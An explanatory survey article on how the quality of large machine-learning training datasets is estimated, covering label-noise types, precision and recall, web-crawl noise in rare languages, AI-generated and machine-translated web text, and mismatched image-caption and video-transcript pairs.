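# Estimating the quality of large training datasets: noise, mismatched examples and dataset cartography

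## What does it mean for a training dataset to be of good quality?

A training dataset is the collection of examples that a machine-learning model learns from. An example may be a web page, a photograph with its caption, a sentence beside its translation, or a question with a worked answer. Most large collections contain errors, and the largest are too big for anyone to read, so the people who build and study them estimate their quality by inspecting samples, running software that flags suspect examples, or training test models on the data and measuring how well those models perform.

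Large training datasets are too big for anyone to read in full. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of web text with about 18 billion documents in English and 11 billion in other languages. At ten seconds per document, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 1,400 years to read a billion documents and about 40,000 years to read all 29 billion. Ten seconds is also too short, since the average English document in the collection has about 900 tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading speed also varies with the material. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of web-crawled text in many languages, reports that a native speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while a volunteer facing an unfamiliar language could need two hours for 100 sentences.

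A language model can do the reading instead. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) measured a cost of $3.42 per thousand documents when the model saw only the first 400 characters of each. At that rate, one pass over their 26.5 million Slovak documents would cost about $90,000, or about $12,000 counting only token prices. At the higher rate, one pass over a collection the size of HPLT 3.0 would cost roughly $99 million. Oepen and colleagues instead asked speakers of 23 languages to look at between 50 and 1,000 documents per language.

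### How a model learns from examples

In the classic setup, each example has an input and a label. The input might be a photograph, and the label is the recorded answer, such as "dog". The model predicts a probability for every possible label, perhaps 70% for "dog", 25% for "cat" and 5% for everything else. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the recorded label gets a higher probability. It doesn't check that the label is right, so if a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", training raises the probability of "cat". Training may make several passes through the whole dataset, each called an epoch.

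Ordinary web text has no separate labels. A language model trains on it by predicting each token from the tokens before it, so the tokens themselves are the labels, even where the text contains mistakes.

Models also turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. Embeddings make it possible to compare different kinds of items, such as an image and a caption, or an English sentence and a Turkish one.

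After training, developers test the model on examples it has not seen. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes in-distribution tests, which use examples sampled from the same dataset as the training examples, from out-of-distribution tests, which use examples collected independently. The difference matters for data quality because an in-distribution test can contain the same labelling mistakes as the training data. If the people labelling a dataset marked every wolf as a dog, a model that learned this mistake would lose no marks for it on the in-distribution test.

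### Correct data and useful data

Wu's (2026) survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs*, found "no consensus definition" of data quality, though nearly all the studies it covers use the term for correctness or cleanness. According to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), the international standard ISO 5259 instead counts data as good when it meets an organisation's requirements for a specific context, which engineers shorten to "fitness for use". A record is correct if it matches the facts, but its usefulness depends on which model someone is training, for what purpose, and on what other data.

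A record can be correct but useless for training. A second copy of an accurate encyclopedia article is as accurate as the first, but according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), it adds no new knowledge, wastes computation and makes the model more likely to memorise particular passages. Such copies are common. *K2-V2* (2025) removed about 17% of its documents as exact duplicates and still had 40 billion left. Whether a document is redundant can also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that two documents with the same meaning in different words have increasingly similar effects on training as models become more capable.

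A record can also be flawed but useful. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a large model write worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and kept 594 that ended in a wrong answer. They trained smaller models on either these solutions, 594 solutions written by people, or 594 machine-written solutions with the right answer. One of the smaller models, Gemma-2-2B, solved 29% of the test problems after training on the human solutions, 38% after training on the correct machine-written ones, and 40% after training on those with wrong answers.

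One reason is that a solution with a wrong answer may consist mostly of sound steps and one slip. The other, unrelated to correctness, is that machine-written text is closer to what the small model would produce itself, and so easier for it to learn from. When the large model merely paraphrased human solutions to harder problems, the small model's score on those problems rose from 17% to 20%. A fairer test of correctness therefore compares right and wrong solutions from the same source, and the right ones usually gave better results. Training on right solutions gave a score of 23% on the harder mathematics problems, compared with 19% for wrong ones. On a number puzzle that requires an exact chain of operations, the scores were 36% and 16%. Solutions that were nonsense throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, lowered the harder mathematics score to 8%.

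Other experiments support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, got better results from training on all 1,000 of their worked solutions than on just the 421 with correct answers, but the filtered set was less than half the size and each of the two tests had only 30 problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) kept the dataset size fixed and found that replacing about 10,000 wrong-answer solutions with additional correct ones left the average score on general reasoning about the same. People therefore find out how useful a dataset is by training a model on it.

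### Kinds of fault

Noise is any part of a dataset that is wrong, irrelevant or mismatched for the intended use, so the term covers faults that have little in common.

A label error is an example whose recorded label differs from the one a careful judge would give under stated criteria. Swayamdipta and colleagues show one from WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences in which the solver fills a blank with one of two names. In the sentence, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's was sloppy, and the solver must choose which of them was careless about their work. The recorded answer is Amy, but it should be Cynthia. An ambiguous example is one on which informed people disagree. In another WinoGrande sentence, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot in the mornings and Samuel can't, and the solver must choose which of them has to be at work at ten. The recorded answer is Aaron, but Samuel is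 just as plausible.

A misaligned pair consists of two items that are stored as a match but do not correspond. Kreutzer and colleagues found the English phrase "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" paired with a Kongo sentence about Paris being the capital of France. Each half is fine by itself, so checking the halves separately will miss the fault. They also found content that is not language, such as a row of unreadable symbols given as the Kurdish translation of "organic peanut butter". Text in the wrong language is also common. Oepen and colleagues report that the Bosnian part of HPLT 3.0 is mostly Serbian.

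Software can easily find exact duplicates, but near-duplicates, such as a template reworded from page to page, are harder to detect. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates survive even aggressive cleaning.

### Random, class-dependent and example-dependent error

Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can pose quite different problems, depending on which examples are mislabelled and which wrong labels they receive. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sets out the usual definitions. In the notation used here, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the true label, $\tilde{y}$ is the recorded label and $K$ is the number of possible labels, or classes.

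With random (or symmetric) error, every label has the same probability $\delta$ of being wrong, and all the wrong labels are equally likely:

$$P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i) = \frac{\delta}{K-1} \quad \text{for } j \neq i.$$

With ten classes and a probability $\delta$ = 18% that a label is wrong, each of the nine wrong labels has a 2% chance, so a dog is as likely to be labelled a truck as a cat.

With class-dependent error, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. A table of probabilities $T_{ij}$ gives the chance that an example of class $i$ is recorded as class $j$. Dogs, for example, are recorded as cats fairly often but hardly ever as trucks. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling as the standard example, since people confuse classes that look alike.

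With example-dependent (or instance-dependent) error, the probability of a wrong label also varies within a class, so it is written $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$. Islam and colleagues deliberately produced such errors by degrading images. As the contrast drops in a photograph of a dog, the fur and snout disappear, and the remaining silhouette could be a black cat. A handwritten 4 whose open top fills in could be read as a 9.

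Random errors push a model in different directions, so much of their effect cancels out. A model can learn systematic errors, which recur in the same direction, as if they were a rule. Errors concentrated on difficult examples are also a problem because a model's own predictions are least reliable as a check on those examples. Islam and colleagues tested Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two well-known methods for training on partly wrong labels. With labels from degraded images, both methods failed in ways they did not at comparable noise rates when the errors came from fallible labellers.

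Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, trace the errors back to the labelling itself. They treat the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as the true value plus three deviations:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ the annotator's consistent tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ a one-off slip. An annotator without medical knowledge may reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures both times they see it. Another annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is may still mark that claim false when tired, and only this kind of mistake closely resembles a random flip.

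### Noise rate, precision and recall

The noise rate is the share of examples in a dataset that are noise of a stated kind. Two further measures describe how well a person or a program finds the noise. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly wrong. Recall is the share of truly wrong examples that are flagged. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 labelled photographs and a program that flags 400 of them:

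| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The noise rate is 5%, since 500 of the 10,000 photographs are noisy. The program flagged 400 photographs, and 300 of them are noisy, so its precision is 75% (300 out of 400) and its recall is 60% (300 out of 500). The share it flagged, 4%, is close to the noise rate only because its 100 false alarms partly offset its 200 misses.

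Precision is easier to measure than recall because someone only has to check the flagged examples, or a sample of them. Measuring recall requires a search for errors among the 9,600 photographs that the program passed, where a sample of 100 would contain about two. Many audits therefore report only precision. Šuppa and colleagues found a rule, based on web addresses, that identifies 1.4 million Slovak pages as the output of a machine-run content farm. A native speaker labelled 19 of those pages and judged 74% of them defective, which gives a rough estimate of the rule's precision, with a 95% interval from 51% to 88%. As Šuppa and colleagues point out, this doesn't measure how many such pages the rule misses.

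### Wrong by which criteria?

All these figures depend on what someone decided to count as wrong. Oepen and colleagues asked their inspectors to mark "unnatural" text, such as word lists for search engines, heavy boilerplate or very obvious machine translation. Of two people who inspected Czech documents, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%. The guidelines left each inspector to decide what counted as unnatural, so the two figures measure different things and averaging them would be a mistake.

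Different rules for counting errors can produce very different error rates from the same data, even when each rule is clear. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted an upper bound on quality, so they counted boilerplate such as "Reference number: 13634" as correct when its translation matched, and told annotators to forgive small mistakes. Under a stricter rule, more of the same sentences would have counted as noise. Ranking datasets by their published error rates is therefore risky. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) cite estimates of 5.8% for the image collection ImageNet and 23.9% for TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations in text, but the two datasets have different tasks and different rules for calling a label wrong.

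Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reserve "error" for cases where an annotator did not follow the instructions. If the instructions do not settle the case, the problem is ambiguity, and retraining the annotator will not fix it. If the item contains too little information, no instructions will help. Some labels depend on the annotator's values. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) likewise separates labels that people give for invalid reasons from differing labels that are all valid. Agreement between annotators does not rule out error, since they may all misread an instruction in the same way. If nobody wrote the criteria down, a disagreement about a label easily turns into one about what the criteria are.

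Not every label is a matter of opinion. Harvey and colleagues point out that labelling a photograph of a tree "strawberry" is wrong even if nobody knows the tree's species. But a noise rate should be reported with the criteria used to measure it. Šuppa and colleagues counted a document as defective if it was in another language, mixed languages or was junk, but not if it was merely "noisy". By these criteria, 8% of 25 randomly chosen Slovak documents were defective, though they had to clarify what "junk" meant partway through the labelling.

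## Why do datasets collected from the web contain so much noise?

Much of the noise in web data is already on the web, because people can earn money from pages whether or not the text is good. The software that turns web pages into a dataset removes some of this noise, misses some and adds new errors. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of this process for HPLT v2, an earlier release of the HPLT 3.0 collection.

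### From web page to training text

Suppose someone posts a recipe on a food blog in Asturian, a language of northern Spain that closely resembles Spanish. The first step in collecting it is the crawl, in which a program downloads a page, then the pages it links to, and so on. Burchell and colleagues started from 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million gigabytes) of pages from two non-profit archives, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. A crawler downloads spam along with recipes, and it can't reach pages that require a login. He and Govindan (2026) point out in *DeGenTWeb* that Common Crawl doesn't open pages in a browser, so it captures little of the text on pages that need a browser to generate it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that only 58% of the 195 billion page captures Common Crawl made between January 2019 and August 2026 had at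 least 500 characters of main text.

The blog page also has a menu, a cookie notice and links to other posts. Extraction software has to separate the recipe from the rest, and it can keep too much or too little. Burchell and colleagues used a popular tool called Trafilatura but turned off its fallback method because the fallback left most of the boilerplate in place. They accepted that they would lose some documents. Extraction shrank the data to 62 terabytes, about a 75th of its original size, yet the most frequent phrases in the finished dataset still included a lot of boilerplate, particularly from Wikipedia and blogging platforms. Extraction can also garble text. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) found PDFs that had turned into strings of accented letters, and text in old fonts that came out as nonsense words.

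Next, a classifier labels the recipe's language. HPLT v2 covers 193 language varieties, and Burchell and colleagues discarded any document whose label had a probability below 50%. A wrong label puts a page into another language's dataset, which is a serious problem for rare languages.

Burchell and colleagues next deduplicated the documents with MinHash, a fast way to estimate the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of text fragments that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. They grouped documents with a similarity of at least 0.8 and kept one from each group. Two pages with 100 fragments each, 80 of them shared, score 80/120, or 0.67, so both stay. The grouping can also remove distinct text. If page A resembles page B, and B resembles page C, they keep only one of the three, even if A and C score below 0.8. Because they deduplicated each crawl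 separately, a page that two crawls captured can still appear twice.

Finally, rule filters remove documents that look bad. Burchell and colleagues dropped documents that had fewer than 500 characters or averaged fewer than five words per segment, pages on a list of adult sites, and pages that a quality-rating program scored low. These rules would remove a good recipe of 400 characters and could keep a fluent article full of false statements. Before looking for machine-generated text, He and Govindan applied a similar set of rules, written for the training dataset Dolma. About a fifth of the newest websites whose pages survived were still mostly machine-generated.

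### Why rare languages attract so much noise

Suppose a language makes up 1 in 100,000 web pages. A detector finds every page in that language but also wrongly accepts 0.1% of all other pages. From 10 million pages, it collects the 100 true ones and about 10,000 false ones. Only about 1% of the resulting dataset is in the right language, even though the detector classified about 99.9% of the pages correctly. To reach a precision of 90%, the detector could wrongly accept no more than about one in 900,000 of the other pages.

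Caswell and colleagues give the general formula. If $x$ is the share of web text in the language, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of other text that it wrongly accepts), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}.$$

A test set with equal amounts of text in every language hides this problem, because it makes $x$ far larger than it is on the web.

Caswell and colleagues at Google measured the effect in a crawl of about 100 billion documents. Their language detector covered 224 languages, and its median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.8% on clean test sentences. They kept a sentence only if its predicted language matched the most common prediction for its document. They then asked people to check samples of 100 to 1,000 sentences per language, focusing on less widely used languages. Each checker spoke the language in question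 or a closely related one. In the median dataset, only 5.5% of sentences were in the right language.

The errors were also systematic. Half of the dataset for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times. The detector relied on short sequences of letters, and several of those in "essay" are common in Oromo. Most of the "Chechen" text was Russian with a space between every letter. Most of the "Uyghur" text was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, and the detector had learned to recognise those languages only in Cyrillic.

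Median precision rose to 47.5% with word lists, which kept only sentences containing at least one word distinctive to the language, and to 71.2% with a larger neural detector trained partly on the noisy crawl. The better method depended on the language. For Oromo, precision was 80% with the word lists and 33% with the neural detector, but for Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, it was 4% with the word lists and 83% with the detector. Precision for Swiss German, which is easy to confuse with standard German, never exceeded 16%.

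More recent results are better, at least for languages with more text online. Burchell and colleagues inspected about 200 documents in each of 22 languages from the cleaned version of HPLT v2. For most languages, 0–3% of the documents were in the wrong language, but the share was 7% for Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 31% for Asturian. The inspectors checked languages they spoke, which were mostly more common than those in the 2020 study, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much detectors have improved. Detectors still confuse closely related languages, as the mostly Serbian "Bosnian" text in HPLT 3.0 shows.

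### Machine-translated text

A page in the right language may still be a poor machine translation. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for such text by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in. They began with 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had found in Common Crawl by comparing embeddings across languages. They joined pairs that shared a sentence, so "hello" with the Spanish "hola" and "hello" with the Portuguese "olá" became one group of three languages. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

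Of these translated sentences, 57.1% were in groups of three or more languages. The average group size was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

Thompson and colleagues used CometQE, a model trained on human ratings of translations, to score the quality of a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions. The average score was 74.5 for sentences that appeared in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. The drop occurred in all eight directions, and differences in sentence length did not explain it. They concluded that machines had produced most of the translations of sentences that appeared in many languages.

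This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded who or what translated each sentence. The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences, not of all web text, and only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones in the underlying crawls had any translation in the data. The method may also overestimate the amount of machine translation, because the embeddings of machine translations are closer to the original's than those of human translations, and because crawlers follow links from a page to its own translations. The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, so the figures describe the web before ChatGPT and today's translation systems.

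Some machine translation is easy to remove. Burchell and colleagues dropped pages whose HTML contained traces of translation software. This doesn't remove translations that the publisher pasted in as ordinary text.

### Text from language models

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have become another major source of web text. This text is noise for a developer who wants examples of human writing, and newer models trained on it pick up the habits of older ones. Model-written text can still be useful for other purposes, and some of the machine-written mathematics solutions described earlier were better training data than human ones.

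Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers have counted different things. Visokay and colleagues sampled whole crawls, including old pages, as did Bestvater, Smith and colleagues in the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only new articles. He and Govindan counted sites whose prose is mostly machine-generated.

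| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
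| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived that year | Early 2026 | 21% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

All these estimates rely on detectors, programs that classify text as human-written or machine-generated. False alarms distort the estimates most when AI text is rare. He and Govindan calculate that if 5% of sites were machine-generated and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about a sixth of the flagged sites would be false alarms, even if the detector caught every machine-generated site. They reduced false alarms to 0.12% of human-written sites by judging each site on 15 pages together.

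Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by running their detectors on pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web. They had set their main detector to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. The detector also missed about 28% of fully AI-generated English test texts.

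These two error rates distort the count in opposite directions. If $p$ is the true share of AI text, a detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ flags a share

$$q = pr + (1-p)f.$$

With $r$ = 72% and $f$ = 4.5%, the detector would flag about 6% of pages if the true share were 2%, and about 25% if it were 30%. It therefore overstates the amount of AI text when there is little and understates it when there is a lot. Solving for $p$ corrects the count:

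$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of pages. Their 17% estimate for pages with no English is less certain because the detector caught only 36% of AI-generated test texts in other languages, and those texts were produced by models from around 2023.

Bestvater and colleagues used the same main detector but found AI text on only 10% of English pages, compared with 33%. According to the study's methodology, published by Pew Research Center, they chose a cut-off to match the results of a commercial detector, and at that setting the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. They did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. They also used Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, whereas Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and excluded pages with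 too little of it. Neither study measures how much each difference contributes to the gap. The 35% figure for newer pages has a separate weakness because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

Detectors also fall behind as models improve. In He and Govindan's data, the share of mostly machine-generated sites rose from 2.0% among those first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% in early 2026. The fall may not be real, because their system missed all 67 sites they made in September 2026 with Wix, a commercial website builder, and every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector recognised all the Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the open one. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

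Graphite's estimate has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite used three commercial detectors, each of which missed less than 2% of test articles on average, but the test included no models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the share among new articles has levelled off, the share in whole crawls can keep rising as newer pages replace older ones. Visokay and colleagues found that that share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026.

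### Why people publish these pages

Low-quality pages are cheap to make and can still bring in money. Graphite estimates that a human-written article costs hundreds of dollars, and a model can write one for far less. In their Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 80% of mostly machine-generated sites and 60% of the others. Many of the mostly machine-generated sites belong to ordinary businesses, including plumbers and clinics.

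Other websites exist mainly to show advertisements. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account, each on a narrow subject such as eggs and each with a single fictitious author. Together they had over 290,000 posts. A crawler can collect each post as a separate document, so one owner's posts can take up more of a dataset than the work of thousands of careful writers. Such sites also have little reason to win readers' loyalty. Only 3.1% of the mostly machine-generated sites had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of other sites.

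Publishers can reuse a cheap article by translating it into many languages. Thompson and colleagues took 100 English sentences of conversation or opinion that also appeared in many other languages, and searched for their sources. Most came from articles that took little expertise to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suggest that publishers write such articles in English for advertising revenue and then machine-translate them to earn more, though the study covered only one topic and one language.

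Search optimisation, the practice of making pages rank higher in search results, produces noise that few people are meant to read. One group of 32 near-identical sites in He and Govindan's data had no advertisements. Their generic articles linked to other sites, which paid a Russian network called SAPE for links to raise their rankings. Some publishers also take over old web addresses, so a list of trusted addresses can go out of date. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

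How well machine-generated pages rank depends on the search engine. He and Govindan found that 64% of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 returned at least one mostly machine-generated site in the top 20 results, and that these sites ranked almost as high as the others. Graphite, by contrast, reports that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, and suggests that this is why their share of new articles has stopped growing.

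## How do image, video and translation pairs become mismatched, and how is the mismatch measured?

People who build paired datasets usually collect items that appear together on the web, or that a model scores as similar, and store them as matches without checking that they correspond.

For images, the text usually comes from alt text, a description that website owners can attach to an image for people who use screen readers. Many owners leave it out, fill it with a placeholder or write it to rank higher in search results. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images that had it, 10.9% had uninformative text, such as the word "blank".

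Rules can remove the worst of this. *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes how Google built Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million captioned images, without human annotators. Filters for image size, shape and adult content discarded over 65% of the candidates. Text filters, which removed hashtags and search-engine phrases among other things, then passed only 3%. A fluent caption that belongs to a different picture can still pass these text filters.

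In translation datasets, a model sometimes predicts which sentences are translations of each other. Thompson and colleagues studied sentence pairs found by a search that used an embedding model, LASER, and could match sentences from unrelated websites. Two sentences on the same subject can have similar embeddings without being translations of each other, as with the map of Paris and the sentence about France's capital mentioned earlier. Native speakers who checked two similar collections, CCAligned and WikiMatrix, found many wrong translations.

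### Speech and pictures in videos

In a cooking video, what the cook says often doesn't match what is on screen. The cook may talk about how the dish tastes, which no frame can show, or explain how to chop the onions long before picking up the knife. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, measured how often this happens in HowTo100M, a dataset of about 1.2 million instructional YouTube videos with transcripts from speech-recognition software. In 80 random videos, 10 hours in total, they marked whether each sentence described something visible and, if so, when it was on screen.

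Only 30% of the sentences matched anything shown in the video, and only 15% matched what was on screen when they were spoken. By this standard, about 85% of the pairs are misaligned in a dataset that pairs each sentence with the frames shown while someone says it. Shifting the text in time could repair about a sixth of those pairs, but the rest have no matching frames.

The estimate rests on roughly 4,900 sentences, from 80 videos averaging 61 sentences each. These provide less evidence than the same number of sentences from separate videos would, because a presenter who chats a lot does so throughout the video. All 80 videos came from the food and entertaining category, after software had dropped videos whose transcripts didn't look English and fixed repeated lines and broken sentences. The rates could be different for other categories, such as car repair, or for the raw transcripts.

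Han and colleagues also tried to correct the timing automatically. They trained two networks to predict separately when the content of a sentence appears on screen. Where the two predictions overlapped, they used the new time for training instead of the transcript's. The best version placed 49% of the visible sentences within the right stretch of video, compared with 31% for an earlier model trained on HowTo100M.

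### Are 3% to 20% of Conceptual Captions pairs mismatched?

Papers on misaligned pairs often give this range. *BiCro* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives it and cites the 2018 paper that introduced the dataset. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives "at least 3%" and cites a later paper.

The 2018 paper reports ratings of captions, not a count of mismatched pairs. Three people rated each of about 4,000 captions as good or bad. At least one rater chose "good" for 96.9% of the captions, at least two did for 90.3%, and all three did for 78.5%. The two ends of the range seem to come from the 3.1% of captions that no rater called good and the 21.5% that at least one rater called bad.

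The upper end therefore includes captions that two out of three raters approved. By majority vote, just under 10% of the captions were bad. The share that were mismatched is probably smaller, because a rater could also reject a caption that belonged to its image but described it badly.

The measured rate of mismatch also depends on what the raters can see. For *WIT* (2021), a dataset of images and text from Wikipedia, three raters judged each of nearly 4,400 examples. They judged 3.3% of the English captions irrelevant when they saw the image and the page title, but 0.6% when they also saw the page's description. A photograph of a plain brick house captioned "Birthplace of the composer", for example, can look mismatched to a rater who doesn't know what the article is about.

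A caption can also relate to an image without describing it. *Clue* (2020) sorts 5,000 random Conceptual Captions pairs by how the caption relates to the image, with separate categories for captions that describe what is visible, captions about how the picture was made or presented, and irrelevant captions. Yang and colleagues divide pairs into well-matched, weakly matched and mismatched. A single mismatch rate doesn't show whether weakly matched pairs were counted as mismatched.

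### Alignment scores

For larger datasets, builders use an alignment score, a model's measure of how well two items match. The usual one is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but suppose an image has the three-entry embedding (2, 1, 2) and a caption has (1, 2, 2). The numerator is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, each length is $\sqrt{9}=3$, and the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. For a second caption with the embedding (−2, 2, 1), the numerator is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the score is 0.

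The most common model for scoring image-text pairs is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs from the web. Training raised each image's similarity to its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts in the batch. Good pairs typically score around 0.3, far below the maximum of 1, so someone has to decide what counts as a low score.

In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to build a public dataset of about 400 million pairs. They searched Common Crawl for images with alt text and downloaded them. They dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or an image file smaller than 5 kilobytes, and removed duplicates with the same web address and text. Then they discarded every remaining pair with a CLIP score below 0.3. They chose this threshold by looking at examples, but didn't report how many they looked at or how many mistakes they found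 on either side of it.

Later datasets used other thresholds. According to Hong and colleagues, the English part of LAION-5B, a larger successor, used 0.28. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways to filter image data, kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. That meant a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a pair that scored 0.26 on both would pass only with the larger one. Keeping a fixed share also does not measure the noise rate, since the filter would discard 70% of a dataset even if every pair were aligned.

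To find out what a CLIP-filtered dataset contains, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, looked at 500 pairs from LAION and recorded what in each image matched the caption:

| What matched the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---:|
| The picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The picture, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and text in the image | 19.1% |
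| Only text in the image | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

Pairs in the last row often came from missing image links. With 500 pairs, sampling error alone puts their true share at roughly 2% to 6%. This low share suggests that the filter removes most unrelated pairs or that there were few to begin with. The sample contains none of the pairs that the filter discarded, so it can't show which explanation is right or how many good pairs were lost.

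### Captions that repeat text in the image

The 20.7% of pairs that matched only through text include many book covers whose captions repeat the title. These pairs are aligned, and they would be useful for training a model to read. But Maini and colleagues wanted a model that recognises objects, and for that purpose the pairs are noise despite their high alignment scores.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on all of the nearly 2 billion images in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and in 61% of those, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the image. To measure the text's effect on the CLIP score, they erased it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average score of images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing randomly chosen areas of similar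 shape lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. The average without the text was still above the 0.28 threshold, but some pairs would have fallen below it.

Maini and colleagues built a filter called T-MARS, which scores image-caption pairs after hiding any text in the image. Software finds the areas that contain text, without reading it, and paints them over with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores the altered image against the original caption, and the filter discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. A book cover with nothing but a title scores badly, but a labelled wine bottle can still score well because it still looks like a wine bottle. Models train on the unaltered images. On a pool of 64 million pairs, one type of model trained on the remaining half classified 32% of ImageNet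 test photographs correctly. The same type of model reached 26% when trained on the whole pool, and also 26% when trained on the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores.

### People and languages that the filter removes

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million pairs and compared the pass rates of different groups. Because the data didn't record who was in the pictures, they ran commercial face-recognition software on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering. This rose to 63.9% afterwards because the pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for images labelled male. Among the youngest faces, however, images labelled female were both more common and more likely to pass. Pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people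 were also less likely to pass than those with other identity words.

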